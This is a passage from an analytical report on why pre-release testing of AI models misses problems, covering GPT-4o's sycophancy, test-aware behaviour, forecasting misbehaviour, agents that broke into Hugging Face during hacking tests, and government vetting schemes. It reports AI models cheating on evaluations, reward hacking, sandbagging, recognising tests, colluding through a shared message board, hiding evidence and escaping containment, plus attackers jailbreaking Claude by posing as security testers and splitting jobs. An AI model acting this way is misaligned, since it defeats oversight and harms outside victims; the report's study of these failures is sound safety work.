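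They also cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a developer relying only on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

Even when a test covers the right subject, its result may not hold in a slightly different set-up. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, notes that tests of a model's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the test's design.

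One remedy is to write new tests after each failure. OpenAI did this after problems with a model that works on long tasks, and says better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This approach works well against repeats of a known failure, but the failure has to happen first.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

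OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery.

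OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company therefore had to choose whether to trust good scores or a few testers' impressions. It trusted the scores, and later said this was the wrong decision. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before release.

A pre-release test could almost certainly have caught the flattery. It was common enough for OpenAI to notice within two days of the full rollout, and it appeared in ordinary conversation. Testers could have given the old and new versions the same foolish business plan and compared the replies.

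The A/B test put the faulty model in front of real users, but it measured whether they liked the replies, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added those ratings to the update's training as a reward signal. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good. Testers are more likely to find a fault that training introduced if they measure something that training didn't reward.

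This case also suggests a lower *q*, the chance that a finding changes what the developer does. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its human testers. The company has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

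### Abilities that the testers do not draw out

Testers can also test for the right ability but underestimate it, for example because they gave the model too small a token budget. Some abilities are hard to test at all. Bengio and colleagues point out that measuring a dangerous ability may require having the model do dangerous work, such as some of the tasks in developing a weapon.

When a model cheats on its tests, it creates a different problem, because testers can no longer tell what it can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Its estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating.

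METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would mark its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

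| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removes all the data for several of the longer tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

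METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That is reasonable, but METR's verdict did not come from its own measurement. If Sol had been far ahead of the trend, METR would have had to learn this mainly from OpenAI's scores.

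A model may also deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that experimenters have observed this, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. These results show that models can hide an ability, but it is much harder to determine whether any released model has hidden a dangerous one from its testers.

### Models that recognise a test

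Tests are often easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 taking several kinds of test or talking to ChatGPT users, then asked separate copies of the model which transcripts came from tests. The copies correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each kind of test, and mislabelled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. The cues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

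A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also looked at GPT-5.2's reasoning. In tests of whether it would behave as intended, it explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It thought about how its work would be monitored or scored in 62% to 76% of the test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

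Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of their conduct. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

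Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra may have carried out its simulated supply-chain attacks partly because it suspected that the environment wasn't real. Recognition is less of a problem in tests of ability, because a model that recognises a hacking exercise will usually still try to complete it, unless it is sandbagging.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That reasoning would not apply to a later model that had learned to avoid detection.

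### Changes after the tests

Developers keep changing a model after they release it. By April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. It tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. Its early assessment of one faulty update was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had tested the combined version, but not for sycophancy. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

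A model's behaviour in use can vary even between updates. Williams and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved each week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from users and how much from the company.

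Users also find new uses for a model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. A test designed around the earlier uses would have understated the danger even if the model had stayed the same.

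### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

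The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also used software to split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source programs for security testing. Their own software was mainly a framework that connected these programs to Claude and kept track of the attack.

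A pre-release test could probably have shown that Claude had most of the ability needed for the attack. Anthropic says that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it was struck by how quickly attackers had put them to use at scale. Testers with a simulated network, the same open-source programs and enough time to build a similar framework could have watched Claude attempt a whole attack. Outside testers with only a few days of access would have struggled to do this.

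Testing the safeguards would have been harder. Red-teamers could easily have tried the story about working for a security firm. But a standard set of harmful prompts, sent one at a time, would not have exposed the weakness, because each of the attackers' requests looked harmless. Testers would have had to run a long, disguised campaign and check whether Anthropic's monitoring detected it. Anthropic would then have faced a difficult choice about the fix, because real security testers send many of the same requests, and a model that refused them all would be much less useful to defenders.

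Anthropic could not have learned from any test that this group would choose Claude, or whom it would attack, so the miss was more about safeguards than about ability. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it does not say how its pre-release tests had covered this kind of attack. It does report that the danger was limited because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

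### How many clean trials it takes

Some failures escape testing simply because they are rare. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. The highest failure rate *f* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is about −*f*, so

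*f* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%. To rule out a rate of 3 in 100,000, testers need about 100,000 clean trials. At $10 an attempt, the average for UK AISI's hacking tasks, that would cost $1 million. Testers typically run a model ten times on a cyber range, and if it fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/*n* when *n* is this small).

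Even a failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations would have happened 15,000 times a week in 2025 if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had held just one conversation.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. New kinds of failure are harder to notice because nobody knows what to look for. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for unknown kinds of misconduct, they assumed that there could be up to ten such kinds and that their automated audit might overlook any that appeared fewer than ten times. On those assumptions, they could rule out only rates above 2.86 per 100,000, whereas the simple formula would have given a bound of 0.43 per 100,000.

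The trials must also resemble the situations that matter. Asking a model the same question 100,000 times does not give 100,000 independent trials of how it treats the public. Even a perfect sample of ordinary conversations can't establish a limit on what an attacker could achieve, because attackers look for requests that work and reuse them rather than choosing requests at random.

### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

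Williams and colleagues tried to make the tests as close to real use as possible. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model then wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content, inventing facts and claiming to have finished work that was not done. The researchers used the share of bad replies as a forecast and later compared it with the new model's behaviour after release.

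The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier models after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved the method afterwards, and registered new forecasts before looking at the results.

They compared the simulation with an older kind of OpenAI test, made up of real prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. They used both to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older tests in 16.

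The older tests made six errors in predicting the larger changes, three of them about extremist content. The tests for that content found no failures in any model, so they predicted no change. In real use, the failure rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and model, the forecasts correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is probably less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a method can get a high correlation just by telling the common ones from the rare ones.

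A forecaster could also assume that nothing will change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not statistically significantly better than this assumption. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). If the simulation had no real advantage, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two-thirds of the time. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

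These are some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method can give useful advance notice, as it did when it forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple. The largest forecasting error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for information. A user who sees that the model used the browser may trust the answer more, even though the model looked nothing up. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing what the credit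 was meant to encourage.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues say their method would have revealed the behaviour before release if OpenAI had used it then. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew about the behaviour, and the model's system card describes a specific test for it. The simulation still predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

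The researchers blame most of this error on differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. When they ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, much of the gap remained, so a change in what users asked could not explain what remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which they say they have since fixed.

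Tools are a harder problem, because a model in a simulation can't be allowed to send real emails or change real files. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and other records, a model asked to tell the simulated session from the real one was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic imitation makes it harder for a model to recognise the test, but the researchers have yet to show that it makes forecasts of misconduct after release more accurate.

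All the named authors work for OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it can predict its models' behaviour. But they reported that their main hypothesis failed, and they corrected an error that had favoured their method. Outsiders cannot repeat the work with OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to give an independent tester a rough idea of which problems are common.

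The study measures ordinary misconduct and provides little evidence on whether a model could help someone make a virus or take over a company's network. Its main data also exclude business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and software that connects directly to the models. A sample like this would miss an espionage campaign run through a coding agent, such as the one that used Claude Code. It would probably also miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it, and ruling it out would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

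### What a clean result supports

A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the tests are more likely to catch a dangerous flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such a flaw. If the tests would catch it 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, so the developer has learned very little.

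Tests can have a high chance of catching common faults in ordinary use if they measure the right thing. A clean sycophancy test on GPT-4o would have been good evidence that the model was not sycophantic. A clean capability evaluation can also be convincing if the testers used large budgets, removed the model's refusals and gave it good tools, and the model still failed at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. A narrow failure on a small budget is much weaker evidence. Clean results are weakest as evidence against misconduct that a model might hide when it recognises a test, and against attacks that nobody has thought of.

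A developer with a clean result can therefore claim that one version of a model, with the safeguards and tools used in testing, did not show a specific failure more often than a stated rate in the situations tested. That is enough to support a limited release, or to show that a new model is no worse than the last one on the same tests. It does not justify switching off post-release monitoring, which is how OpenAI noticed the flattery and Anthropic noticed the hackers.

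Developers could also make their claims easier to check. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing the expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour in the system card and comparing it with the actual rate after release. After several models, readers would know how often a developer's reassuring forecasts had been right, at least for failures common enough to measure.

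## Harm that occurs before release, including during tests

A test cannot prevent harm that happens before it is finished, even if it detects every danger. Some evaluators therefore think developers and governments focus too much on release as the time to check a model.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing a model just before release can be too late to prevent some harms. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company has access. Thieves could steal the weights or the know-how for building a similar model. Employees could misuse the model before its release. The model might also pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself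 to outside computers.

METR adds that the risk of theft is harder to eliminate than the other risks. A company can quickly stop using a model internally, but thieves can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

The argument is stronger if companies use their most advanced models internally long before releasing them, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a co-author, went further in July 2026, writing that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already" (quoted by Axios). Such harm could occur without a thief or dishonest employee. His claim assumes that a capable model with the wrong goals will act on them when it can, and that training and tests give it the chance. It doesn't cover criminals' misuse of a well-behaved model, and most criminals get access only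 at release.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hobbhahn wrote just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks. In each, the model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and it switches off the usual filters to see the model's full ability.

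METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, describes what happened when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in July. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but from July 8 agents used a shared internal service to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

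Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

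Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to the agents, and on July 20 the staff connected the two investigations.

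Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and blocked some of the routes agents had used. It restarted the cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

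The independent investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and say these agents were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the main source on its own missed warnings, though its account is fairly credible because it is so unflattering.

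When OpenAI's new monitoring of models' written reasoning raises a severe alert, OpenAI expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitor would detect something new.

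### Other test intrusions

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases in which models under test took unplanned or forbidden actions. Some reached the internet and broke into sites, so far without significant consequences.

During testing, Anthropic's models broke into three real companies. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. A security vendor and 14 other systems installed it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. That account comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI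 agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He counts about 30 incidents that the four companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and over 80 when he includes other documented cases.

Misconfigured isolation explains Anthropic's intrusions better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. Both companies, though, believed a barrier was in place when it wasn't.

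The companies were also slow to find out. TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. With delays this long, a developer could release a model before learning what it had done during tests.

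### How far these events support the objection

The incidents support METR's warning about unintended behaviour much more than its other warnings. None of the incidents involved an outsider stealing a frontier model or an employee misusing one. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model as an example of accidental spread. But LLaMA leaked after Meta had begun sharing it with researchers, so release had already started. Theft and insider misuse may still be serious risks, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about both.

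The OpenAI agents also may not fit Hobbhahn's description of a smart misaligned model. They broke into another company to get a better score on a test, and their plan relied on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. OpenAI attributes their behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. The incident is good evidence that a capable model can do harm during a test, but weaker evidence about whether a model would hide a long-term aim and wait for an opportunity.

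METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. As the podcast host Wiblin summarises it, the report concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue operations inside a company. That conclusion is about what models could do, and the incidents disclosed since July make it easier to believe.

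The events also complicate the case for testing, because the harm came from the tests. The calculation of whether testing repays its cost therefore needs another term on the cost side, *R*, for the expected harm that the tests cause:

*p* × *q* × *H* + *A* > *C* + *D* + *R*

Suppose one in 200 rounds of cyber tests leads to an intrusion that costs outsiders $10 million. Then *R* is $50,000 a round, far more than the roughly $6,000 computing cost estimated earlier for a model like Claude Opus 4.6. The intrusion rate and the damage are both invented, but they show why a tester might sensibly spend several times the computing cost of a test on containing it.

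### What containment costs

After the intrusion, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It shut down work on the internal model's whole family, locked away the weights and stopped training models derived from it. Even lower-risk cyber tests did not restart automatically. These measures delayed research, and OpenAI learned less about what its next model could do while the tests were off.

Investigating an incident is expensive too. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits for running models. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike and outside lawyers.

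Mathur reports that Anthropic, as a longer-term investment, had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If each employee costs $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), 100 of those now moving cost $50 million a year, five times the budget of the US testing centre. Anthropic would need much of this work even if it never tested for dangerous capabilities, so only part of the spending is a cost of testing.

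Spending more won't make a test environment completely secure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard for people to build an environment that can contain something much smarter than they are.

### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies are NIST, the standards body that houses CAISSI; the National Security Agency; and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity. The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

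It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An event that could foreseeably have become such an incident counts as a near-miss. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing harm, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

Several of the practices match what went wrong at OpenAI:

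| What happened at OpenAI | What the agencies recommend |
| --- | --- |
| Agents communicated through a shared service | Use single-use infrastructure where possible and limit agents to intended channels |
| The monitors of written reasoning did not cover the test | Monitor agents' actions and reasoning, and keep the monitors out of their reach |
| Staff let a run continue after the alert of June 27 | Set severity criteria in advance, shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents |
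| Tests resumed on July 7, and agents escaped again | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident before restarting |

The last recommendation would probably have made the most difference, because OpenAI had already found and repaired part of the problem before the attack. But checking the new controls against the old incident works only if the company understands what happened, and the leaders handling the July outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

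National Law Review reports that the practices also call for a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, though one assessment can cover several runs. Work should start only when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk. Companies should notify affected outsiders and, after making any legally required reports, voluntarily share further information with the government.

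The lawyers writing there expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in court. TechRadar's contributor objects that the practices are written for AI companies, although none of the known victims was training or testing such an agent. He wants organisations to keep their own records of what agents do on their systems. That seems sensible, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response to cover AI.

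### Checks that start earlier

In 2025, METR favored earlier tests, better forecasts of what a model will be able to do, stronger internal security and more openness about unreleased models. At a minimum, it wanted companies to test a model for dangerous capabilities before many employees used it.

OpenAI's records offer some support for testing at intervals during training. When the company looked back at a training run that contributed to the internal model, it found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Someone checking every few weeks might have seen the trend before July. Ten rounds of cyber tests at $6,000 each would add only $60,000 in computing costs, but each round would give agents another chance to escape.

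A review before internal use would come after the model is trained. In November 2026, alongside its delay to the next training run, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. This covers less than annawang's proposed legal minimum, which would apply to all internal use except safety tests. Two weeks is also short compared with the 69 days that passed at OpenAI between the first message on the agents' board and the discovery of what the agents had done to Hugging Face. The wait will help only if people use it to look for problems, and it would not have prevented an intrusion that took place during a test.

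Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The METR investigation suggests what they could add. The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after it reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more. The team read more than a thousand transcripts of the incident, which outsiders who could only query the model could not have done.

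Investigators working inside a company still face pressure to stay on good terms with it. METR admits it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its wording and cuts, although it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which METR says could take weeks or months.

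A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before a large training run would put the check before the dangerous model exists, the only point early enough to deal with theft of the model. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models, forecasts and the company's security. Dario Amodei's proposed law would similarly require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training or internal use.

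At the start of December 2026, these checks rested mostly on voluntary commitments:

| Check | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Tests during training | OpenAI has committed to alignment tests throughout a model's life, including for models used only internally |
| Wait before internal use | Anthropic has adopted 14 days for using a new model to improve later ones; annawang's legal minimum is only a proposal |
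| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them; Amodei's plan to make them compulsory is not law |
| Safety case before large training runs | The October practices recommend a risk assessment, which is voluntary; Amodei's compulsory version is not law |

### Why release still matters

METR calls tests before release probably necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or weapons. It emphasised other measures partly because companies had neglected them. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants governments to step in before development starts, also calls pre-release testing "necessary but not sufficient".

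Release multiplies the number of people who can misuse a model. Suppose one session in a million leads to serious misuse. If 5,000 employees each hold 100 sessions a week, the company should expect one case every two weeks. If 500 million people each hold one session a week, it should expect 500 cases a week. The true rates are unknown, and the public probably includes a larger share of people with bad intentions than a company's staff. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 depended on this wider access, since the hackers used a product that Anthropic had already released.

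Agents that overstep their instructions can be more dangerous before release, because companies often run them internally with fewer protections. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that ratio held elsewhere, 10,000 unprotected runs inside the company would produce as many attacks as a million protected runs outside it. Hobbhahn's claim that release is no longer the important barrier is therefore persuasive for misbehaving agents, but not for criminals and spies, who mostly have to wait for a developer to give them access.

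## Who vets models today, and how much the public sees

Vetting frontier models before release matters because release remains an important barrier. At the start of December 2026 there were six main vetting schemes: two inside the US government, one agreed between the White House and AI companies, and one each in Britain, the European Union and China. Four questions help to compare them: whether the tester is independent of the developer, whether it has enough access to find a serious danger, whether it publishes its results, and whether a bad result can stop a release.

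A tester can prevent harm by stopping a release or warn buyers by publishing what it found, and either power is useful without the other. A tester with neither depends on the developer's willingness to listen, and the public may never learn whether the developer listened.

| Scheme | Independent of the developer? | Enough access? | Results published? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
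| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Yes, but one agency head both sets the threshold and applies it | Unknown; up to 30 days | No | Not under the order |
| CAISSI | Yes, but under growing White House influence | By agreement; about a week in the disclosed cases | Not since June 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | Yes | Often deep but short, and others can withdraw it | Often | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Strong legal right to demand it | No duty to publish | Yes, though developers need no approval to launch |
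| China's filing and assessment | Partly; developers do much of the testing | Enough to test a model's answers | Only a list of cleared services | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| White House accord | Partly; each company hires its own auditor | Not specified | No commitment to publish | Only if the company decides to stop |

### The American framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to models that are exceptionally good at hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, calls for a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model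 for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners. If partners then have the model to themselves for two weeks, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public gets it up to 44 days after the government does.

The order doesn't specify what the testers can do with the model in that time. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would apply only to top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software.

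The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence or approval, but developers still have reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or try to become trusted partners.

The administration finished the framework at the start of August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

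The NSA is more independent of AI companies than most private evaluators are, because it doesn't rely on them for money or for access to its own files. But nobody outside the government checks its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

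A bad result has no legal effect under the order, but the US government can stop a model with export controls, without relying on the tests. It shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 this way that summer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes that decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have run tests days before the shutdown, but the results apparently had little effect.

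### How CAISSI went quiet

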